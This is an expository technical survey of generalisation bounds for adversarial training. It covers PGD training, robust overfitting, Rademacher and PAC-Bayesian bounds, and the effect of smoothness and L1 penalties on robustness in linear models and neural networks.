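# Generalisation bounds for adversarial training, and how smoothness and L1 penalties affect robustness

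## What does it mean for adversarial training to generalise?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, where an attacker can make a neural network give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training alters each training example in whatever small way most increases the current model's error, then fits the model to the altered version, whereas ordinary training uses the original examples. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, still count it among the most effective defences.

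A model that withstands attacks on its training examples may still fail when new examples are attacked, and this happens far more often than the success of ordinary deep learning would suggest. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) studies the problem in linear regression and very wide two-layer networks. It proposes two remedies, a smoother version of the attack and an L1 penalty on the model's weights.

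### The attack and the training loop

An attack on a model f with parameters θ adds a perturbation z to an input x with label y. The attack strength ε caps the size of z in some norm. An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of z to at most ε. An L∞ attack can change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255, which can shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

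The adversarial loss on one example is the loss after the worst perturbation within the attack strength:

max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + z), y)

The adversarial risk, R(θ), is the expected adversarial loss over the data distribution. Its training-set version, R̂(θ), is the average adversarial loss over the n training examples. Setting ε = 0 turns these into the clean risk and the ordinary training loss. We can't compute R(θ) exactly because we don't know the data distribution, so experimenters estimate it on held-out test examples.

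Adversarial training tries to minimise R̂(θ). The generic algorithm, in the form that Xing and colleagues analyse, runs as follows:

1. For each training example, find the perturbation that most increases the loss of the current model.
2. Hold the perturbed examples fixed, as if they were ordinary data.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on them with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
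4. Go back to the first step, since the new model has new weak points.

The worst perturbation depends on θ, but holding the examples fixed ignores that dependence when computing the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defend this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the maximum of a family of functions. If exactly one perturbation attains the maximum, the gradient of the adversarial loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. If two perturbations tie, the adversarial loss can have a kink, where there is no single gradient. The theorem also requires a continuously differentiable loss and an attacker who finds the true maximum, and neither condition holds for typical networks. For those networks, Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training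 images fell steadily.

Linear models have a formula for the worst perturbation, but deep networks don't, so the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation within the attack strength, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a step to raise the loss. If the step goes past the limit, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process. For an L∞ attack, each step adds or subtracts a fixed amount in every coordinate according to the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each coordinate of the perturbation z to lie between −ε and ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255.

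PGD can get stuck at a local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points were far apart but had almost the same loss, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD still gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss. The team's wide CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also cites evidence that attacks of this type overestimate robustness. Measured adversarial risk therefore tends to be lower than the true risk.

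### Gap, excess risk and consistency

We write θ̂ for the parameters that training returns. A model can "generalise" in several senses, and papers do not always make clear which is meant.

The robust generalisation gap, R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂), is the amount by which the trained model's adversarial risk exceeds its average adversarial loss on the training set. The excess adversarial risk, R(θ̂) − R(θ°), is the amount by which the trained model's adversarial risk exceeds that of θ°, which has the lowest adversarial risk of any model in the class. A training method is consistent if its excess adversarial risk tends to zero in probability as the amount of training data grows. A consistent method may still perform poorly at every practical sample size.

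A model can have a small generalisation gap and still have a large excess risk. Consider the null model, which predicts zero for every input. No attack can change its prediction, so with squared loss its adversarial loss is y² at every attack strength. The average of y² over a large training set is close to its expectation, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. But if a much better model exists, the null model's excess risk stays large however much training data is added.

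A large gap is a warning sign, but a model with one can still predict well. A model that interpolates fits the training labels exactly, including their noise, so its clean training loss is zero and its clean gap equals its entire clean risk. In some known settings, such models predict new data about as well as possible. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reviews this phenomenon, called benign overfitting.

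Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, use a standard identity to connect the gap with the excess risk. Let θ̄ be the model with the lowest average adversarial loss on the training set. Then

R(θ̂) − R(θ°) = (R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)) + (R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ̄)) + (R̂(θ̄) − R̂(θ°)) + (R̂(θ°) − R(θ°))

The first bracket is the gap. The second is the optimisation error, which is how far training fell short of the best possible fit to the training set. The third cannot be positive, since θ̄ minimises R̂. The last averages to zero over random training sets, because θ° does not depend on the training set. So on average, the excess adversarial risk is at most the gap plus the optimisation error.

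The identity shows that a model can have a small gap and still be bad, because its optimisation error may be large. For example, stopping after one gradient step usually gives a tiny gap and a model that has learned almost nothing. Training for longer reduces the optimisation error but may widen the gap, and how good the model is depends on the sum of the two. To bound the gap, Xiao and colleagues study uniform stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when one training example changes.

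A model can have low excess risk and still not be robust, because the benchmark R(θ°) can itself be high. If the attack is too strong for any model in the class to withstand, even a consistent method converges to a model that fails against it.

### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Linear regression with squared loss is the only setting here where the adversarial loss can be written in one line. The model predicts θᵀx, the weighted sum of the inputs, and its error on the clean input is the residual r = y − θᵀx. A perturbation z changes the residual to r − θᵀz, so the attacker wants θᵀz to be as large as possible in absolute value, with the opposite sign to r.

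The dual norm gives the limit. For an attack measured in a given norm, the dual norm of θ is the largest value of |θᵀz| that any z of size 1 can produce. For L2 attacks it is the L2 norm of θ, and for L∞ attacks it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. By Hölder's inequality, |θᵀz| is at most ε times the dual norm, and the attacker can always choose z to reach that limit with either sign. The worst absolute residual is therefore |r| plus ε times the dual norm, and squaring it gives the adversarial loss:

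(|y − θᵀx| + ε‖θ‖_dual)²

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) uses this formula to replace the search for a worst perturbation with an ordinary convex minimisation over θ.

Suppose θ = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = 8. The model predicts 7, the residual is 1, and the clean loss is 1. Let ε = 0.1.

- Under an L2 attack, the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The attacker moves against the direction of the weights, with z = (−0.06, −0.08). The prediction falls to 6.5, the residual grows to 1.5, and the loss is 2.25.
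- Under an L∞ attack, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7. The attacker lowers both inputs by the full 0.1. The prediction falls to 6.3, the residual grows to 1.7, and the loss is 2.89.

If the weights are (7, 0) instead, the prediction on this input is still 7, but both dual norms equal 7, so both attacks give 2.89. Spreading the weight over two inputs therefore weakened the L2 attack but not the L∞ attack. This difference grows with the number of inputs. A model with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 100, so an L∞ attacker can move its prediction a hundred times as far as an L2 attacker with the same ε.

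The formula also shows a trade-off in adversarial training, since shrinking the weights makes the second term smaller but usually makes the residuals larger. The absolute value and the norm can also create kinks in the formula.

### Robust overfitting

Much of the later theory tries to explain an observation from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can, because longer training rarely hurts test performance. To test whether the same holds for adversarial training, Rice and colleagues ran PGD-based training to convergence on four image datasets and tracked the error under attack, which is the share of test images the network misclassified after a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs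 100 and 150. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they continued training publicly released robust models.

On CIFAR-10, the test error under L∞ attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% while the training error under attack kept falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset. In the table, "best" marks the point in training with the lowest test error under attack, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs. Both sets of results are from Rice and colleagues.

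| Dataset | Attack | Error under attack, best (%) | Error under attack, end (%) | Clean error, best (%) | Clean error, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | L2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
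| ImageNet | L∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Early stopping recovers most of the robustness lost to overfitting. When 1,000 training images were held back to decide when to stop, a smaller CIFAR-10 network ended with 46.9% error under attack, compared with 46.7% at the best point in its run. Plain PGD training with early stopping also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Larger networks did better overall but still overfitted. The widest network's error under attack fell to 41.8% during training, then rose to 48.8% by the end.

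The same experiments include a case where the generalisation gap was small but the model was bad. When Rice and colleagues penalised the weights very heavily, the training and test curves coincided and robust overfitting disappeared, but the networks ended with higher error under attack.

The cause of robust overfitting is still unsettled. Wei and colleagues recently reproduced it, finding it mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe as ε rose to 8/255. They argue that late in training a network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because those features also raise the score of the wrong class. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes robust overfitting to memorised noise, which leaves an image correctly classified but closer to the decision boundary. That account fits the CIFAR-10 figures well, since clean error fell slightly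 while error under attack rose by 8 points, but it fits the ImageNet figures less well, because clean error rose there too.

It is also unclear how much of this the linear theory can explain. Xing and colleagues caution that the overfitting in their high-dimensional analysis comes from the many input dimensions, whereas the overfitting Rice's team observed comes from the networks' many parameters.

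### Smoothness and flatness

Three properties go by similar names in this literature, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

A loss is smooth in the parameters θ if, for some constant L, moving θ by a distance t changes the gradient with respect to θ by at most L·t. Gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L then never increases the loss. Taking the worst case over attacks can make a smooth loss non-smooth. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example. Let the input be x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is smooth in θ. The attacker raises x to 1 + ε if θ is positive and lowers it to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the adversarial loss is therefore (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. With ε = 0.6, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. *Smoothness Analysis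 of Adversarial Training* (2021) notes, however, that the adversarial loss stays smooth where the worst perturbation varies gradually enough with θ.

Smoothness in the inputs concerns the gradient with respect to x. It determines how well the gradient at one point approximates the loss across the whole region open to the attacker. When the loss is close to linear there, a single gradient step finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, as Mądry and colleagues saw at small attack strengths. The loss in the one-dimensional example is also smooth in x, but its adversarial version still has a kink in θ.

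Flatness describes how much the loss rises when a particular set of trained weights changes slightly, while smoothness describes how fast the slope of the loss changes. For a single weight w, the function 0.001|w| has a kink at zero but is very flat around it. The function 1000w² is smooth but has a sharp minimum at zero. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 raises the first function by 0.0001 and the second by 10.

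Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness by adding random noise to the weights, running a new attack on the network and recording the average rise in adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, the minima grew sharper during robust overfitting, and across many training methods flatter minima correlated with lower adversarial loss on test images. The correlation depends on measuring flatness carefully. Rescaling the weights of one network changed a standard measure of curvature from 1,990 to 505 or to 7,936 without affecting its robustness, so Stutz and colleagues scale the noise to the size of each layer's weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a robustness guarantee derived from curvature alone fails by a factor of more than 210.

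### The L1 penalty

The second remedy that Xing and colleagues propose is an L1 penalty, which statisticians call the lasso and which is much older than adversarial training. It adds λ‖θ‖₁ to the adversarial training loss, where λ is a constant and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The L1 penalty sets some weights exactly to zero, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the data alone would favour the value a > 0, and training minimises (w − a)² + λ|w|. For positive w the slope is 2(w − a) + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative, so the slope is positive for all w > 0 and the best choice is w = 0. Ridge regression, which penalises the square of the weight instead, minimises (w − a)² + λw² and gives w = a/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and a = 0.3, the L1 penalty gives w = 0 and ridge gives w = 0.15. The results differ because the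 slope of the L1 penalty is λ for every positive weight, while the slope of the squared penalty, 2λw, shrinks to zero with the weight.

In a linear model, an input with zero weight cannot carry noise into the prediction, and an attacker gains nothing by altering it. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights to zero, is therefore attractive when there are many inputs and few examples, provided that only a few of the inputs matter. Under attack, this condition has to hold for the most robust model. Xing and colleagues show that correlations between the inputs can give that model many non-zero weights even when the true relationship has few.

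## How much data do bounds that cover every model in a class require?

For a model fixed before the training data is drawn, the average adversarial loss over n random examples approaches the adversarial risk at a rate of about 1/√n. For a trained model, the average loss is a less reliable estimate of the risk, because training selects the model for its low loss on those examples. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between average loss and risk for every model in a class at once. The bound then holds for whichever model training returns, but it gets looser as the class gets richer.

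### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class is by how well its members can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each training example zᵢ, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the function g in the class G whose values best match the tosses, then average the quality of the match over all possible tosses:

Rad(G) = average over σ of the maximum over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ)

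A class with a single function has complexity 0, since the coin tosses cancel out on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the n examples has complexity 1, and its success on the training set is no evidence of how well it will do on new data.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model in the class satisfies

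R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 2 Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where Rad is the complexity of the class of losses. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the complexity decides whether the bound is useful.

The theorem applies unchanged to the adversarial loss, because this loss is also a function of one example with values between 0 and 1. The Rademacher complexity of the class of adversarial losses is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity. It is harder to calculate than ordinary Rademacher complexity because it contains a maximum over attacks inside the maximum over models.

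### Linear classifiers under L∞ attack

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx. Its margin on an example is yθᵀx, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The strongest L∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖θ‖₁, by the dual-norm argument used above for regression. If the loss falls as the margin rises, and changes at most L times as fast as the margin, then the complexity of the adversarial losses is at most L times that of these worst-case margins.

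Yin and colleagues compared the complexity of the worst-case margins with that of the ordinary predictions. If the class contains all weight vectors with L2 norm at most W, the attack adds at most εW√(d/n), where d is the number of inputs. If the limit W applies to the L1 norm instead, the attack adds at most εW/√n, which does not depend on d. For a limit on the Lp norm, the factor is d^(1−1/p), so p = 1 is the only case without a power of d. The proof for the L2 case is short:

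1. Let u be the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v the average of σᵢ. The complexity under attack is the average, over coin tosses, of the maximum over θ of θᵀu − εv‖θ‖₁.
2. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The first part, θᵀu, gives the ordinary complexity.
3. The second part is at most ε|v| times the largest L1 norm in the class. On average |v| is at most 1/√n. The largest L1 norm is W√d, which a weight vector reaches when all its entries have the same size.
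4. For the lower bound, reverse every coin toss. The average does not change, but the sign of v does. Averaging the two versions cancels the attack term and leaves the ordinary complexity, so an attack never makes the complexity smaller. A similar step cancels θᵀu and leaves a constant times εW√(d/n).

The dependence on dimension is therefore a property of the complexity itself, and a better proof could not remove it.

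A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values. The table gives the terms for n = 50,000, ε = 8/255, W = 1 and colour values between 0 and 1, along with upper limits on the ordinary complexity for comparison. In the L2 case, the limit is W times the length of the longest input, divided by √n (Khim and Loh, 2018, *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*). In the L1 case, it is W√(2 ln(2d)/n) times the largest input value (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020, *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*).

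| Limit on the weights | Ordinary complexity, at most | Extra term under attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm ≤ 1 | 0.248 | 0.0078 |
| L1 norm ≤ 1 | 0.019 | 0.00014 |

The extra term is 55 times smaller for the L1 limit, but the L1 class is also smaller. Every weight vector with L1 norm at most 1 also has L2 norm at most 1, but a vector with L2 norm 1 can have an L1 norm as high as 55.4. Suppose the best robust classifier spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 inputs and has L2 norm 1. An L1-limited class contains it only if W is at least 55.4, and at W = 55.4 the extra term is 0.0078 again. The L1 limit helps only if some good classifier has a small L1 norm, which usually means it relies on few inputs.

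The table also shows that the attack adds little to the limit for L2-bounded weights. Even if a typical colour value is 0.5, so that a typical image has half the maximum length, the ordinary term is 16 times the extra one. The ordinary term has no explicit factor of d, but it also grows with √d because the length of an image does. So for linear classifiers on images, the theorem shows that robustness adds a real amount to the limit, but not that this amount dominates.

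Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 images at a time from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made versions of each image with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, adjusting the brightness to keep its L2 length the same. The robust generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels. This design isolates the attack term well, because the lengths that govern the ordinary term stay fixed while an L∞ attacker gains more pixels to change. In a separate test, stronger L1 penalties reduced the gap.

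Awasthi and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks in any norm. For an Lr attack and weights with Lp norm at most W, the extra term is at most

(εW/(2√n)) · max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1)

and the attack term in their lower bound is smaller only by a factor of √2. The dimension drops out exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Against L∞ attacks this again requires p = 1, but against L2 attacks an ordinary L2 limit is enough, which is why the choice of penalty should suit the attack. For L∞ attacks the formula also halves the extra terms in the table.

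Khim and Loh separately limit the L2 norm of the weights to M₂ and their dual norm to M_dual. They bound the complexity by (M₂ · length of the longest input + εM_dual/2)/√n. The attack adds a term proportional to M_dual, whatever the dimension, and there is no need to compare classes of different sizes.

### An example where robustness needs more data

A large complexity means that some model in the class may have a large gap, but it does not prove that a sensible learner will return such a model. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a case in which robustness does require more training examples. The data come from two separated spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, one for each class. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, a constant number of examples is enough to classify clean inputs, but resisting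 L∞ attacks needs a number proportional to √d.

A numerical example shows where the √d comes from. The inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates, and the two classes are centred at (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1). Each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 5. The learner does not know the centres, so it uses the average of yx over its training examples as its weights.

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5. On a new clean input the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are rare. But the noise gives the weights an L1 norm of about 40,700. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by half this norm, about 20,000, so nearly every prediction becomes wrong.

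With 100 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.5 and the L1 norm falls to about 10,100. The same attack now lowers the margin by about 5,000. The remaining 5,000 is nine times the margin's standard deviation, so the classifier is robust.

One training example is enough for clean classification if the noise per coordinate is at most about d^(1/4). At that noise level, the L1 norm of the averaged weights is roughly d · d^(1/4)/√n, so the attack overcomes a margin of about d until n is of order √d. Small errors in many weights almost cancel on a clean input, but an L∞ attacker can exploit all of them at once. This result depends on the high noise level and doesn't establish how much extra data natural images need.

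### Counting labellings

The VC dimension, an older measure of richness, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, if the VC dimension is finite and there is enough data, minimising the training error will, with high probability, produce a model nearly as accurate on new data as the best in the class.

In *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed that this guarantee fails under attack. A learner is proper if it always returns a model from the class. They constructed a class with VC dimension 1, and a set of allowed perturbations, for which no proper learner succeeds however much data it has. They also proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner. Their learner takes a majority vote over many models from the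 class, and the resulting model may lie outside the class. The amount of data their guarantee requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

Adversarial training as described above is proper because it returns a single network with the chosen architecture. The negative result therefore rules out a general theorem that a finite VC dimension is enough for adversarial training to succeed, but does not imply that it fails on any particular class of networks.

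Linear classifiers do not have this problem, but a bound based on their VC dimension would not show that learning is any harder under attack. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) that this VC dimension does not increase under attack. Rademacher complexity does distinguish the attacked case from the standard one, because it takes the sizes of the weights and inputs into account.

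### Deep networks

Deep networks show large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack, which theory needs to explain. Yin and colleagues report that the Mądry team's method reached about 96% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images but only 47% on its test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts the gap for later, better methods at about 20 percentage points (roughly 80% in training and 60% in testing). A bound on the error rate is informative only if it is below 1, and it would have to be near 0.2 to explain a gap of this size.

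Yin and colleagues proved that the dependence on dimension persists in networks. For the class of networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector) that multiply to at most r, the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times rε√(d/n). They contrast this with an earlier upper bound for clean data that depends only logarithmically on the dimension. The comparison is not exact, because the clean result also limits a second norm of each weight matrix, which makes its class smaller.

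An upper bound is harder to obtain because there is no formula for the worst perturbation of a network's input. Awasthi and colleagues derived one for networks with a single hidden layer, and it contains the factor √(d(m + 1) ln 36), where m is the number of hidden units. For example, a network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set might have 1,000 hidden units, with the L1 norm of each unit's incoming weights at most W and that of the outgoing weights at most Λ. For ε = 8/255, the bound on the complexity is then about 15WΛ. But no output of such a network can exceed about 1.03WΛ, even under attack, so the bound is uninformative. Awasthi and colleagues call the dependence on the number of units problematic, and propose replacing it with a count of the activation patterns that the attacked training examples produce.

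Another approach replaces the adversarial loss with a larger quantity that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh let the attacker choose a different perturbation for every path from the inputs to the output, which can only help the attacker. Yin and colleagues used a convex relaxation of the attack on networks with one hidden layer, and avoided an explicit dimension factor by limiting the L1 norm of the first layer. Both methods give valid upper bounds on adversarial risk, but they compare that risk with the larger quantity's average on the training set, which may be far above the actual adversarial training loss. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* therefore argues that these methods do not bound the robust generalisation gap.

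### A bound from the norms of the layers

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) gives a bound for networks of any depth. PAC-Bayesian arguments add random noise to the trained weights and measure how far the resulting distribution of weights is from one fixed before training. If a lot of noise can be added without changing the network's outputs much, the two distributions can overlap more and the bound is smaller.

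Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate the result for L2 attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights satisfies

error under attack ≤ R̂_γ + C · √( [(B + ε)² k² h ln(kh) Φ + ln(kn/δ)] / (γ²n) )

- The left side is the share of new examples that an attacker can make the network misclassify.
- R̂_γ is the share of training examples on which the correct class, after the worst perturbation, leads every other class by no more than γ. Raising γ increases this term and reduces the next.
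- B is the largest L2 length of an input, and B + ε is the largest length after an attack.
- k is the number of layers and h the number of units in each. These factors come from the noise that the proof adds to all the weights.
- Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of F²/S². Here S is the layer's spectral norm and F its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The product limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input, and F²/S² is roughly the number of directions in which a layer acts strongly.
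- C is a constant that the statement of the theorem leaves out.

An earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues had an extra factor that depended on the attack and could be very large. Xiao, Sun and Luo removed it, so their bound has the same form as the corresponding clean bound, except that B + ε replaces B. For an image of length 28 and ε = 0.5, this raises the main term by less than 2%. Any larger difference between clean and robust generalisation must enter the bound through the trained network's norms and its margins under attack.

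The bound is not informative at realistic sizes, as a short calculation shows. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, cannot produce a lead larger than √2 times (B + ε) times the product of its spectral norms. If γ is above that limit, R̂_γ equals 1 and the bound is useless. If γ is below it, the input length and the product of norms cancel, and the square root is at least

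√(k³ h ln(kh) / (2n))

because F²/S² is never less than 1. For a modest network with 5 layers of 1,000 units and n = 50,000, this is 3.3. No choice of weights brings the bound below 1 unless C is smaller than about 0.3, which is unlikely because the lemma behind the theorem already contains a factor of 4. Even with C = 1 and the best possible weights, reducing the square root to 0.2 would take about 13 million examples. If F²/S² is 100 in each layer instead of 1, the figure for 50,000 examples rises from 3.3 to 33.

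Classical bounds for clean data have the same weakness. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) evaluates the main term of a standard Rademacher bound for a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288. With a billion examples, the term is about 365.

Chu also bounds the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity. For ReLU networks, the bound is ε times a product of layer norms, with no explicit factor for width or depth. It does not shrink as n grows if the attack strength stays fixed, so more data cannot improve it.

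Bounds can grow more slowly for special architectures. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies networks whose layers share one weight matrix and imitate the steps of an algorithm for reconstructing a signal from incomplete measurements. The bound on their generalisation gap grows roughly as √(L log(1 + ε)), where L is the number of layers and ε is the attack strength. The earlier bounds in Kouni's comparison grow as ε times a product of spectral norms. Kouni's result covers attacks that take a single gradient step, so it does not extend to the worst perturbation or to PGD.

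### A bound from the distance between distributions

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, drop the restriction to a particular class of models and allow every mathematically well-defined classifier, including ones that give probabilities for each class. They bound the excess adversarial risk of the best classifier for the training set by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the data distribution. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

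Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit ε on the perturbation with a penalty that rises smoothly with its size. They show why with three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An attacker who can move each input by up to 1 in L1 norm can bring all three to the origin, where the best classifier is wrong two times in three. If the third point is shifted left by a tiny amount, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with the others, and the lowest possible adversarial risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3. With a hard limit, two almost identical distributions can therefore have very different adversarial risks, so a bound on the difference in risk cannot be proportional to the distance between the distributions.

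Bounds this general require a lot of data in high dimensions. For d ≥ 3, the expected distance and the bound both shrink as n^(−1/d). For d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, that factor is 0.996, so the bound is less than half a percent smaller than it would be with one example. Halving it takes 2^3,072 times as much data. Kim and Kwon also prove a version for bounded data in which a smaller intrinsic dimension can replace d. If images behaved like data of dimension 20, halving the leading term would still take about a million times as many examples.

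### The missing algorithm

A bound of this kind holds for every model in the class or, in Kim and Kwon's case, for an exact minimiser of the training objective. It does not depend on how training found the model. When robust overfitting occurs, a training run passes through a more robust network than the one it ends with. Both networks belong to the same class, so a bound that depends only on the class puts the same limit on their generalisation gaps. The PAC-Bayesian bound can differ between the two networks because it depends on their norms and margins, but it is too large to certify either.

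The step size, the number of steps and the starting point all affect which model gradient descent returns. Bounds based on uniform stability account for the first two and depend on how smooth the adversarial loss is in the parameters. For linear models, it is also possible to work out which weights gradient descent approaches.

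## When does gradient descent reach the most robust linear model?

In linear regression on Gaussian data, the adversarial risk has an exact formula, so we can calculate which linear model is the most robust and check whether training finds it. Xing and colleagues prove that a smoothed form of adversarial training finds this model when there are far more examples than input dimensions.

### The adversarial risk on Gaussian data

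Each label follows y = θ₀ᵀx + noise, where θ₀ holds the true weights. The inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the inputs. Under an L2 attack, the adversarial risk of a model θ takes three steps to derive:

1. The residual r = y − θᵀx equals (θ₀ − θ)ᵀx plus the noise. It is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + σ², which is also the clean risk.
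2. The adversarial loss is (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², which expands to r² + 2ε‖θ‖|r| + ε²‖θ‖².
3. The average of r² is s², and the average of |r| is cs, where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

The adversarial risk is therefore

R(θ) = s² + 2cε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖²

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, had derived the same formula for uncorrelated inputs.

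The risk is convex, so gradient descent cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum. For a single example, |r| and ε‖θ‖ are both convex in θ and never negative, so the square of their sum is convex, and so is its average over examples. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) calls the same risk non-convex, but this argument shows that it is convex.

If the labels contain noise, the risk has a single kink, at θ = 0. The length ‖θ‖ has no gradient there, just as |w| has none at w = 0. Without noise, the risk has a second kink at θ = θ₀, because s is then also a length and reaches zero there.

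### When the best model predicts nothing

A strong enough attack makes the null model the best linear model. Its risk is v² = θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ + σ², the average of y², at every attack strength. To see when another model can do better, move the weights away from zero by a small distance t in the direction of a unit vector u. The clean risk falls at a rate of 2uᵀΣθ₀, while the attack term rises at a rate of 2cεv. The fall is steepest when u points along Σθ₀, where its rate is 2‖Σθ₀‖. No direction lowers the risk if

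ε ≥ ‖Σθ₀‖ / (cv)

and by convexity, zero is then the global minimum.

Xing and colleagues use an example with d = 10 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, true weights all equal to 1 and noise variance 1. Then ‖θ₀‖ = √10, v² = 11 and the threshold is 1.195. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the most robust model is always a multiple of θ₀, so finding it only requires minimising over the multiplier. The table gives the results.

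| ε | Best multiple of the true weights | Its clean risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 5.39 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5.78 | 10.48 | 16.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 106.14 |

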